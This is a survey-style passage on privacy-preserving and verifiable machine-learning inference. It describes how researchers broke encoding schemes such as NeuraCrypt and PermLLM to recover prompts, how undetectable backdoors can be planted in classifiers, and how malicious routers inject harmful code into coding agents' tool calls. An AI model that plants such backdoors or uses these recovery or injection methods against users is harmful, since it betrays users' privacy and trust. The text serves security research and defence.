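*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for hospitals to publish encoded x-rays together with their diagnoses. Each hospital encodes its x-rays with an untrained neural network, whose random weights it keeps as its key. The network cuts an x-ray into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that also depends on the patch's position. It outputs the lists in a new random order for every x-ray. Anyone can train a classifier on the published lists, but only the hospital can encode new x-rays for it.

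Yala and colleagues prove that an ideal encoder gives perfect privacy. Suppose only six x-rays are possible, of which A, B and C are healthy and D, E and F show pneumonia. The ideal encoder randomly picks one of the 3! × 3! = 36 ways to shuffle the x-rays within each group. If the hospital publishes B as the code for a healthy x-ray, the original could be A, B or C. An attacker therefore learns nothing from the code beyond the diagnosis, even with unlimited computing power and having seen all six x-rays.

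Yala and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can build this encoder without knowing the correct diagnosis for every possible x-ray. Carlini and colleagues' argument allows the same exception, since a hospital with that knowledge would not need a classifier. Yala and colleagues used a random network as an approximation and said that their theorem did not guarantee its security. They tried several attacks themselves, which failed, and published a challenge.

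The random network keeps much more structure than the ideal encoder. It processes each patch separately with the same weights, so the same patch in the same position should give nearly the same list in every x-ray. Many x-rays have black corners, so the lists for those corners would recur throughout the collection, whatever order they come in.

Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, solved the challenge perfectly and showed that NeuraCrypt does not meet its designers' formal definitions of privacy. They started with an advantage of only 1% and, helped by several design flaws, built it up step by step into a complete break. A fixed key makes this easier because every published picture is evidence about the same secret. For example, a yes-or-no test that is right 51% of the time is barely better than guessing, but a majority vote over 10,000 independent tests is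 right about 98% of the time.

### Recovering a prompt from shuffled numbers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one in an embedding table. Each layer then updates these lists, which researchers call hidden states. In most current models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it.

Secure multi-party computation handles a model's weighted sums well but is slow at steps like ReLU. *PermLLM* (2024) and two related schemes, STIP and Centaur, save time by shuffling the hidden states and letting one party do these steps on the shuffled numbers. For example, ReLU turns (3, −1, 2) into (3, 0, 2) and the shuffled list (2, 3, −1) into (2, 3, 0), which someone who knows the shuffle can put back in order.

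At some steps, PermLLM shuffles both the order of the tokens and the numbers within each token's list. Three tokens with four numbers each allow 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944 shuffles, and a real prompt allows far more. *PermLLM* therefore calls the chance of guessing the right one negligible.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, guess the text instead of the shuffle. Their attacker has the model's weights and works as follows:

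1. Run the model on every token in the vocabulary, as if each were a prompt of one token.
2. Sort the numbers in each resulting hidden state, and in each shuffled state received from the user. However someone shuffles (0.7, −1.2, 0.1), sorting it gives (−1.2, 0.1, 0.7).
3. Take the token whose sorted state is closest to one of the received states. This is the first token of the prompt.
4. Try every token as the second one, compare the results with the remaining states, and continue to the end.

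A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens, but this attacker tests at most 5 million candidates. Thomas and colleagues used a language model to try likely tokens first, so they needed only about 100 candidates per position. They typically recovered a 50-token prompt in two minutes.

The attack was tested on Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens and hidden states from six layers. When both the tokens and the numbers in the hidden states were shuffled, it recovered every token in 99.0% to 99.9% of texts for Gemma and 97.6% to 98.9% for Llama.

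*PermLLM* had mentioned an attack that matches possible inputs to the shuffled numbers, but assumed that it would need exponential computing power. It also argued that PermLLM avoids this by revealing the shuffled numbers to the user, not the model provider. The attack then only gives users their own prompts, but it becomes dangerous if another company does the user's part of the computation.

In STIP and Centaur, the server has shuffled weights but no embedding table. The shuffled weights are enough to run the model. Many models also reuse the embedding table in their last layer, where the server can read it. For models that don't, Thomas and colleagues suggest that the server could build its own table from repeated requests.

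The STIP and Centaur papers support their schemes with a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other. On average, shuffled hidden states have a lower distance correlation with the input than a single random weighted sum of the input has. The papers take this to mean that the input would be hard to recover. But a single weighted sum can be enough to identify an item on a known list. If three possible tokens give the sums 0.31, 0.58 and 0.94, anyone who sees 0.58 knows it came from the second token. Thomas and colleagues prove that different hidden states are likely to give different sums.

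The conference version of the attack paper, *Hidden No More*, reports that the attack also works against some defences that add noise. The team's later paper, *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues), proposes an alternative that divides a prompt's tokens among several parties.

Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, attacked systems in which several participants each run some of a model's layers. Two of their attacks reconstructed prompts with more than 90% accuracy. A third, which used only a limited number of queries and no additional data, was typically more than 50% accurate.

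### A learned disguise for Qwen3.8-27B

Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, tested a learned disguise for prompts. The user's computer looks up the prompt's embeddings, which are lists of 5,120 numbers, and a small network adds a displacement to each embedding. The host receives only the displaced embeddings and runs an unmodified copy of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They trained the small network to move the embeddings away from their original directions while keeping the model's answers the same. The host can still read the answer, because it produces it in plain text.

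The model answered 1,490 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It scored 82.3% without the disguise and 80.7% with it. With the disguise, 68 correct answers became wrong and 45 wrong ones became correct, so the change was larger than the difference in scores. Most of the damage was to questions on which the model had been almost undecided. Of the 597 correct answers in which it had been most confident, only three changed.

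A simple attack to measure secrecy looked up the nearest entry in the public embedding table for each displaced list. It failed on 30.1% of tokens, so it revealed about 70% of the text. It failed on 41.5% of tokens in prompts of up to 96 tokens but only 13.0% in prompts of more than 384. Reducing the displacement by a fifth lowered the attack's failure rate to 1.1%, yet 48 correct answers still became wrong.

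Roopa and Roopa then broke the disguise themselves. The small network can displace embeddings in at most 1,024 of the 5,120 dimensions, and the rest stay as they were. A version with three dimensions shows why this matters:

| | Original embedding | After the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own token | (4, 1, 2) | (4, 1, 7) |
| Another of the attacker's tokens | (0, 3, 6) | (0, 3, −1) |
| User's secret token | Unknown | (2, 5, 9) |

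The attacker runs the disguise on its own tokens and sees that only the third number changes. It then ignores that number in the user's token and searches the public table for an entry that starts with 2 and 5.

In the real model, the attacker had to remove only 64 directions. On 96 short prompts, the attack recovered all 2,794 tokens that the disguise was meant to protect, whereas simple lookup had failed on 59.7% of the tokens in the same prompts. Keeping the user's copy of the network secret did not stop the attack. When Roopa and Roopa trained several copies and used each to attack the others, they recovered every token in all 42 pairings.

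The attack requires a network trained in the same way and the ability to run it on chosen inputs. Roopa and Roopa did not test this version against an attacker who only watches ordinary traffic. They expect such an attacker to succeed too, because simple lookup already reveals some tokens, which the attacker could use to work out how the disguise moves embeddings. In an earlier trial with a smaller model, an attacker who had to guess the original embeddings recovered nothing.

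A secret key might prevent the attack. Roopa and Roopa describe OSNIP, a similar method from 2026 in which the displacement depends on a key. Its designers reported that an attack succeeded 100% of the time without a key, 0% with the wrong key and 100% with the right one. The 0% result shows that one user's key does not unlock another user's prompts, but not how hard it would be to work out a key from many prompts protected by it.

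### A mask generated by chaos

*Keyed Chaotic Dynamics for Privacy-Preserving Neural Inference* (Fagan, 2025) proposes adding a mask S to the data X. The user combines a secret key with a public number that changes for each query, and uses the result to set up a chaotic system, in which tiny differences at the start grow quickly. The system's final state provides S. The model generates the same mask and subtracts it before doing anything else.

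The model's operator therefore needs the key and can read the data. The mask protects the data only from people who intercept or store it without the key, and ordinary encryption already does this.

Chaos does not guarantee secrecy either. Several of Fagan's proposed rules produce values between 0 and 1. If the mask stays in that range, a masked value of 5.3 must come from an original between 4.3 and 5.3. A one-time pad avoids this by wrapping around, as the bits do in the earlier example, so every original remains possible.

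Fagan reports no attack experiments and cites no attacks on the method by others. He writes that recovering the original data is computationally infeasible in practice, but that the method's behaviour in adversarial settings "remains to be evaluated". He acknowledges that reusing a mask would be unsafe and that the method does not meet formal definitions of encryption.

### A secret order for biomedical models

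Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Key-Embedded Privacy for Decentralized AI in Biomedical Omics*, describe INFL, which lets hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient data. It also locks the finished model with a key. Each locked layer computes

y′ = α(Wx + b) + (1 − α)Δ

where Wx + b is the usual result, α is a fixed proportion, and Δ is a list with one correction per neuron. A small network produces the corrections, and the key is the order in which they belong. For example, with α = 0.5:

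| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual result | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Corrections in the secret order | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Output with the key | 4.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrections in the default order | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| Output without the key | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

If these are class scores, the key holder gets class 1 and the thief gets class 2.

Zhang and colleagues found that the model gave no usable output when an attacker used random coordinates instead of the key, and that its accuracy fell sharply when the attacker ran it without the small network. In their mathematical analysis, they assume that an attacker with the model but no key would use the default order, which they call "the most rational strategy".

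Δ does not depend on the patient's data, so the lock only adds a fixed hidden constant to each neuron. An attacker with some labelled samples could therefore do better by ignoring the secret order and learning the constants by ordinary training. If the lock covers the last two layers of the cancer classifier, which have 32 and 15 outputs, the attacker has 47 numbers to learn, compared with 1.3 trillion possible orders for the 15 outputs alone. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing this attack, and they mention no tests of INFL by outsiders.

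### What these attacks mean for CSPS

None of these outside teams attacked CSPS, and the attack results described earlier come from its designers. But the successful attacks on InstaHide, the shuffled hidden states and the Qwen disguise share a method that also applies to CSPS. In each case, the attacker calculates something that the secret cannot change:

| Scheme | What the secret or disguise changes | What stays the same |
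|---|---|---|
| InstaHide | Signs | Absolute values of the blend |
| PermLLM, STIP and Centaur | Order of the numbers | The sorted numbers |
| Qwen3.8-27B disguise | At most 1,024 dimensions | At least 4,096 dimensions |
| CSPS | Phase at each frequency | Magnitude at each frequency |

The attackers therefore did not need to find the key, however many keys were possible.

CSPS avoids the common weakness of reusing a secret. NeuraCrypt uses one secret network for a hospital's whole collection, and STIP uses one shuffle for many requests, so an attacker can combine evidence from many examples. Each CSPS secret protects only one query and has no pattern to learn. But fresh secrets alone are not enough. InstaHide used new signs, weights and partners for every encoding, and Carlini and colleagues could still tell which encodings shared a picture.

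The data behind a CSPS query has structure, even though the secret does not. Searching the queries for a known picture resembles how Thomas and colleagues recognise a token, but their attack does not transfer directly to unknown pictures. It recovers a prompt one token at a time from a known vocabulary, but each magnitude depends on every pixel, so a provider cannot check a guess about one corner of a photograph separately.

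The impossibility theorems apply to encodings that anyone can learn from without a secret. They do not rule out CSPS, because a CSPS user removes the secret before making the final prediction. But the designers' own attacker learned to classify bound MNIST digits without the secrets, and to that extent the bound images are the kind of useful encoding that the theorems describe.

CSPS's designers also tested it against stronger attackers than most designers here did, but not against attackers that exploit the magnitudes. NeuraCrypt's designers had tested their scheme against several attacks too, and outsiders broke it with one they had not tried.

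## Can a secret stop a provider or intermediary from altering the answers?

The attackers in the last section wanted to read hidden data. A provider that only wants to give the user a wrong answer has an easier task, because it can change an encoded reply without decoding it.

### Changing a reply without reading it

As the cat-and-dog example showed, a Roulette operator can cause a wrong answer by returning a different code. An operator that has matched codes to conditions by counting the codes can also choose which answers to change. In the clinic example, it could wait for the melanoma code and return the code for a harmless mole instead.

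Even perfect secrecy would not stop a provider or intermediary from altering the answers. In Salted Inference with ten classes, class 3 with salt 9 becomes code 2. Suppose the server adds 3 and returns code 5. The device subtracts the salt and gets 5 − 9 = −4, which wraps around to class 6. The server has moved the answer up by three classes without knowing the class or the salt.

CSPS replies are arrays of numbers, so the provider has more ways to change them. It can apply any filter w to the U-Net's output r, and the filter survives unbinding because the order of convolutions does not matter:

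(w ⊛ r) ⊛ s† = w ⊛ (r ⊛ s†)

The right-hand side is the filtered version of what the user should have received. For example, the bound list (−1, −1, −2, 0) from earlier should unbind to (1, 2, 0, 1). If the provider moves every number two places to the right, it sends (−2, 0, −1, −1), which unbinds to (0, 1, 1, 2), the correct list moved two places to the right. Adding a pattern to the reply gives the provider less control, because unbinding scrambles the added pattern.

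By the same rule about convolutions, filtering the bound image before running the U-Net has the same effect as filtering the user's original picture. A provider could blur every skin photograph this way without seeing any of them.

A mild blur might change few answers, because Alam and colleagues blurred some of their training images. A filter of zeros erases the reply, so the prediction network gives the same answer every time. To steer users towards a particular class, the provider could train its own copy of the prediction network on labelled pictures and search for the filter that most often makes the copy choose that class. Nobody seems to have measured how well this would work.

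A provider that recognises the picture from its magnitudes can fully control the answer. It can calculate that query's secret, bind a different picture with it, and run the U-Net on the result. The user unbinds the reply as normal and gets the class of the substitute picture.

Users can check for altered answers by mixing in pictures whose classes they already know, much as SONNI hides test inputs inside encrypted blocks. A provider that alters a random share p of its replies passes all m tests with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. With 50 tests, that is about 0.5% if it alters one reply in ten, and 95% if it alters one in a thousand. CSPS makes the tests harder to interpret because it misclassifies about one in five CIFAR-10 pictures even when the provider is honest. Users also need new test pictures each time, because the provider can recognise repeated ones.

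### Hiding a vote inside the output

CheckNet uses a secret to check replies from an untrusted device. The model's owner sets up two tests before handing over the model.

The first test, CrossCheck, adds redundant outputs. A ten-class network normally has ten outputs, but Comiter and colleagues gave theirs 100. They secretly chose 30 sets of ten outputs and retrained the last layer so that every set could classify the picture by itself. One output can belong to several sets and stand for a different class in each. The owner takes a majority vote of the sets and rejects the reply if too few agree. A provider that raises some outputs at random will probably change only some of the votes.

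The second test, HashCheck, compares the reply with the picture:

1. The owner draws a random matrix, which turns any output of the network into 64 bits.
2. The owner trains a small network to predict those bits from the picture alone.
3. For each query, the owner calculates the bits both ways and rejects the reply if too many differ.

On AlexNet, an older image classifier, HashCheck required about 1% of the computation that the classifier itself needed.

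Comiter and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 with two networks. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that the checks score an altered reply as more suspicious than an unaltered one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Attack | MobileNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Return random values | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Raise some outputs above the highest one | 0.95 | 0.97 |
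| Return the output for a different picture | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Majority voting also corrects some of the altered answers that the checks miss. If the provider changes only a few votes, the remaining sets still give the right class.

The last row of the table matters most. A provider holds the whole model, so it can run a photograph of a dog through it, save the output, and return that output when a user sends a photograph of a cat. The sets then agree on "dog", so CrossCheck detects nothing. The provider doesn't need to know the secret sets to do this. Comiter and colleagues acknowledge that only HashCheck can catch a replayed output. Their figures may slightly understate its performance, since about one random replay in ten would come from a picture of the right class and do no harm.

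HashCheck is inherently limited because its small network has to predict features of the answer from the picture, which is a rough version of the job the owner is outsourcing. If a network with one hidden layer could do this reliably, the owner would have little need for the large one.

The proofs are also weaker than they look. The HashCheck proof gives the chance that random bits pass the check, which is about 1 in 26,000 if the owner tolerates 16 wrong bits out of 64. It doesn't cover replays or how often honest replies fail. The CrossCheck proof assumes that the secret sets have fewer places in total than the network has outputs. In the test, the sets had 300 places and the network had 100 outputs, so the proof doesn't apply there.

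### A secret test of which model ran

SVIP detects cheaper substitutes for an open-weight language model by examining hidden states, which differ from model to model. A trusted third party trains the networks for the test and hands out the secrets. Each query then works like this:

1. The user holds a secret of 48 bits. The provider receives only a list of numbers that the third party calculated from it.
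2. The provider runs the model on the prompt and feeds the last layer's hidden states, together with that list, into a small network. It returns the result, for instance 1,024 numbers, along with its answer.
3. The user's software turns those numbers into a list of 128.
4. The software separately calculates what the 128 numbers should be from the prompt and the secret. It accepts the reply if the two lists are close enough.

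Sun and colleagues first tried a version without a secret. A dishonest provider could work out the expected result from the prompt and search for numbers that produced it. This attack succeeded 99.90% of the time without running any language model. With the secret, the provider no longer knows what result to aim for.

The researchers tested five models with 13 to 70 billion weights against six substitutes with at most about 7 billion. They set the threshold using ordinary chat prompts, then tried it on toxic prompts absent from the training data. The table gives the share of honest replies that the test rejected and the highest share of substitutions it accepted for any smaller model.

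| Requested model | Honest replies rejected: chat | Honest replies rejected: toxic prompts | Substitutions accepted: chat | Substitutions accepted: toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 4.41% | 3.40% | 2.44% | 5.12% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 3.47% | 15.35% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OPT-30B | 3.42% | 2.56% | 0.83% | 0.18% |
| Falcon-40B | 3.02% | 10.30% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.13% | 9.24% | 2.07% | 6.47% |

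The false alarm rate more than quadrupled for GPT-NeoX-20B, although Sun and colleagues describe the increase in false alarms as slight. Users can reduce the effect of such errors by judging a provider on many queries. The test takes less than 0.01 seconds per query, whereas the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to produce a cryptographic proof of one Llama-2-13B query.

A provider can learn to cheat if the secret stays the same for too long. Sun and colleagues simulated a provider that collects prompts under one secret and trains an adapter, a small network that makes the cheap model's hidden states imitate the expensive model's. The attack needed more than 400 prompts to succeed half the time, so they recommend changing the secret every 400 to 600 prompts.

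A provider can also pose as a user and collect pairs of secrets and the lists calculated from them. With 10,000 pairs, an attacker could not recover any new secrets. With 200,000 pairs, it recovered between 12.4% and 40.1% of them, depending on the model, and with a million pairs up to 92.3%. The researchers propose retraining the whole system after 200,000 secrets. That limit seems high, because a provider posing as a user also has the checking software, so it could test each recovered secret and cheat only when it had the right one.

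A larger gap is that the test uses the hidden states of the prompt and does not examine the reply. A provider could run the large model once over the prompt, return the correct numbers, and let a small model write the answer. This saves money because a language model reads a prompt in one pass but needs another pass for every token it writes. The provider could also run the right model and then edit its text.

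*VeriLLM* (2025) describes a similar trick, in which a small model writes the reply and the large model reads it once to produce plausible hidden states. It defends against this by recomputing some of the states and checking whether the large model would have chosen the same tokens. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) considers providers that send SVIP's test queries to the genuine model or store that model's answers in advance. Providers can do either whenever the test happens at a different time from the service it is meant to check.

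### Checking hosted models in 2026

Most users of hosted models receive only text, so they cannot run a test like SVIP's. Auditors instead look for statistical differences between a service's text and the advertised model's. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models produced outputs that did not match those from the published weights.

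A mismatch does not prove fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is, and usually do not document them. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that many audits compare a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, so an honest provider that changes its settings appears to be cheating.

Dishonest providers can also try to avoid detection by substituting the cheap model for only a small share of requests, which *API-TAIL* identifies as the hard case. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) considers a provider that trains a weak model to imitate the features auditors look for. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) concludes that checks based only on outputs are often not very robust, while many stronger checks need access that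 hosted services do not give.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, propose a stronger check called AFTUNE, which requires the provider's cooperation. They criticise SVIP for addressing only the substitution of cheaper models. AFTUNE divides a model into blocks of layers:

1. While answering, the provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the client a hash of them, so it cannot later substitute different numbers.
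2. Afterwards, the client picks a block at random.
3. A trusted execution environment on the provider's side reruns that block and compares the results with the saved ones.

The client never sees the weights, and the protected hardware only has to hold one block at a time. A single spot check can miss cheating, but the chance of catching it grows with each check. If a provider falsifies one of ten blocks in every answer and the client checks one block per answer, each check has a 10% chance of finding the fraud. After 20 checks, the chance that at least one has found it is 88%.

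Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust hardware, but Jin and colleagues say they can take up to 15 minutes for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights. Researchers are also working on proofs that need less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tests its method against an attacker that swaps the most and least likely tokens in a genuine output and then adjusts the model's internal values to match. This attack is closer to arbitrary tampering than substituting a smaller model is.

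### A flaw that was there from the start

All these checks compare a computation with a reference model. They cannot help if the reference model is itself subverted.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor. With a secret key, it can make a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The company can sell this service to applicants.

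One of their backdoors works with any classifier and, like the signature-gated classifier described earlier, responds to a valid digital signature. Someone who can only submit inputs cannot find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, unless they can forge a signature. Seeing some backdoored inputs does not help them make new ones.

An inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also designed backdoors for networks that begin with random features. In one, the company uses the bank's data and follows the agreed training method exactly, but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. The researchers prove that if a relative of the learning-with-errors problem is hard, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even one given all the weights and training data.

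Undetectable backdoors also limit what a safety certificate can establish. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. A dishonest trainer could use an undetectable backdoor to produce a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from these, even though a small change to any input can fool it.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power cannot detect

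The 2022 proofs assume that the inspector has limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, from July 2026, removes that assumption for networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix A that shrinks the input. The trainer picks a secret list of whole numbers z and draws A so that Az is almost zero. Then, for any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The rest of the network receives nearly the same numbers for x and x + z, so it gives nearly the same output. For example, a first layer with the single row (0.7, −1.2, 0.5) turns x = (3, 0, 2) into 3.1. If z = (1, 1, 1), then x + z = (4, 1, 3), which the layer also turns into 3.1.

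An unrigged random matrix of this kind also has such lists, but finding one is extremely hard, whereas the trainer knows one in advance. The rigged matrix therefore looks almost exactly like an unrigged one. If the layer reduces n inputs to m numbers, no test can tell the two apart with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find z, but could not determine whether the trainer had planted it.

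This backdoor makes two very different inputs look alike, which is the opposite of what the one in the loan example does. It could hide something that a detector should notice. The trainer gains far more power to do this than anyone else has. By contrast, people without the key can outperform the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features, one of the designs meant to stay undetected when someone inspects the weights.

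The proof requires a first layer that stays random throughout training, inputs made of whole numbers, and later layers that neither amplify nor shrink differences too much. The accompanying experiment used small pictures of clothing. The result is therefore better evidence of what a trainer could do in principle than of a risk in today's large language models.

### Why checking the computation does not help

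Integrity, as defined earlier, means that Output = Program(Input). If an applicant submits a loan application that triggers a backdoor, the program does approve it. CheckNet's sets can all agree, SVIP's hidden states can match, and AFTUNE can rerun any block and get the same result, because the flaw is in the program they are checking against. AFTUNE can also verify later fine-tuning, but it starts from a base model whose hash the provider has published, so a backdoor already in that model would pass.

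Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three defences:

- **Checking the training.** The company could prove that it followed the agreed procedure, but the bank would also have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from. This works only if the bank hires the company for its computers. If the company also designs the procedure, there is no agreed standard to check against.
- **Further training.** The bank could train the classifier a little more in the hope of damaging the backdoor. The signature-based backdoors can survive this.
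- **Adding noise.** Random changes to each input can disrupt a backdoor if the bank knows how large the secret changes are. A company that knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it.

CSPS users can avoid the problem by training all three networks themselves. In Salted Inference, the provider usually trains the network, so the user has to trust the provider.

### Routers that rewrite commands

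A dishonest intermediary can alter an answer even when the provider is honest and the model is sound. The danger is greatest with coding agents, which are language-model programs that act on a user's computer. The model sends the agent a tool call, a structured instruction such as a command to install a package, and the agent executes it.

Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 28 paid and 400 free routers for *Your Agent Is Mine*, published in April 2026. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full study, the researchers sent a coding agent's traffic through each router, ran every returned tool call in an isolated environment, and watched for malicious behaviour. They also exposed planted passwords and keys to the routers.

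| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took money using a planted cryptocurrency key | 0 | 1 |

Two of the nine routers that inserted code tried to avoid discovery. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only Rust or Go programming projects in which the agent could run commands without asking the user. Other routers may have waited for conditions that the tests never met, so the true number of malicious routers could be higher. The sample also came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so it is weak evidence about the routers that large companies use.

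An honest operator can also lose control of its router. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular open-source router. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the code had access to every request and response on the affected systems.

The study found no major provider that signed its tool calls, so an agent could not tell whether a command came from the model. Defences on the user's side could only judge whether a command looked dangerous. In a synthetic test, a filter that allowed only approved websites and packages stopped every ordinary attack and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless commands. Attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time, for instance by hosting their code on an approved website.

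*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with 400 malicious samples. Without extra protection, the agents' defence success rate was 0%. Approved-command lists and reviews by a language model helped but did not solve the problem, and the researchers call for integrity guarantees from providers.

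### Signing the commands

In May 2026, Luo, Zhang and colleagues designed such a guarantee in *Rewriting the Response Path*. They first showed how little a router needs to change. In one experiment, Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Its code included a function that makes text from strangers safe to display. The router replaced this with a function that marks the text as already safe, which lets attackers run their own code in visitors' browsers. All the tests still passed, and Claude Code reported that it had verified the fix.

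On a larger set of programming problems, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted weakness.

Their defence, sign-c, gives the provider a signing key. For each reply, the provider signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here, s identifies the session and t the turn within it, q is the user's request, c is the tool calls in the reply, and H is a hash function. A small program on the user's computer recalculates b and passes on the tool calls only if the signature matches. The session and turn numbers stop a router from reusing an old reply, and the hash of the request stops it from sending the provider a different request.

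The function κ puts the contents into a standard form because honest routers often reorder fields or change spacing, which would break a signature on the exact bytes. After κ is applied, the hash changes if the command itself changes, but not if its fields are only reordered.

A router could also delete the signature, which would work if the user accepts unsigned replies. To prevent this, the user's program stores in advance a list of the providers that sign and their public keys, and rejects unsigned replies from those providers. The router can still refuse to deliver a reply, but the user will notice.

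When Luo and colleagues replayed 411 altered coding replies, sign-c rejected all of them. In a separate test, it accepted all 694 genuine replies. Signing, checking and optional encryption together added about 3 milliseconds to replies that typically took 18 seconds.

These results come from the researchers' own signing software, which they attached to a popular open-source router. They did not test replies that arrive in pieces or routers that convert between providers' formats. The signature does not cover ordinary prose, so a router could still change a medical answer or an explanation of what a command does. The signature does not hide anything from the router, but optional encryption can hide the message body. The user has to get the program and its keys from somewhere other than the router.

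### Sealing the router

In June, Xie and colleagues proposed AEGIS, a router that works without providers' support. It handles readable messages only inside a trusted execution environment, while the operator manages accounts and billing outside it.

Before using the router, the client reviews its source code, builds the program from it, and records the program's hash. At the start of each session, the hardware signs a statement containing the hash of the program it is running, a random number from the client, and a fingerprint of the encrypted connection. The client sends its prompt only if all three are correct. The protected program then passes messages unchanged between the client and a fixed list of providers.

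Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of attack: rewriting a command, replacing a software package with a malicious one, attacking only under certain conditions, and stealing passwords. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS, which added about 6 milliseconds per request. Unlike sign-c's signature, AEGIS protects the whole reply, including prose and streamed text.

Users have to trust the hardware maker, and the researchers exclude physical and side-channel attacks. Users also have to trust the code review. The protected part has only 851 lines, which makes a review practical, but reviewers can miss violations of the security rules. When the researchers planted ten violations, one coding agent found all ten and another found eight. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages and can block them.

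### Why a hidden answer differs from a signed one

Only the signer can produce a valid signature, so the user can recognise and reject any other. In CSPS and Roulette, no reply is invalid, because any array a CSPS user receives will unbind to something and every code in a Roulette table stands for some class.

Adding a signature to these schemes would stop a router from altering the replies, but not the provider, which would hold the signing key. The user also cannot sign the data in advance and reject any change, because the provider has to change the data to compute an answer. Detecting a false computation therefore takes a separate check, such as a hidden test, a rerun in protected hardware, or a proof.

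| Method | Alteration by a router | Alteration by the provider | Flaw planted in training | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret code or binding (Roulette, CSPS) | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Everyone who handles the reply |
| CheckNet | Often detected | Often detected | Not detected | The model's owner |
| SVIP | Changes to the text not detected | Detects some substituted models | Not detected | The third party that runs the test |
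| AFTUNE | Needs signed records | Detected with some probability | Not detected if already in the base model | The hardware and the published base model |
| Provider signature | Detected in tool calls | Not detected | Not detected | The provider and the source of its public key |
| Attested router | Prevented | Not detected | Not detected | The provider, the hardware and the reviewed code |

Luo and colleagues exclude malicious providers from their analysis, as Xie and colleagues do. A dishonest provider can sign a harmful command, and an attested router will deliver it unchanged. The signature would give the user evidence that the command came from the provider, but it would not prove which model produced it.
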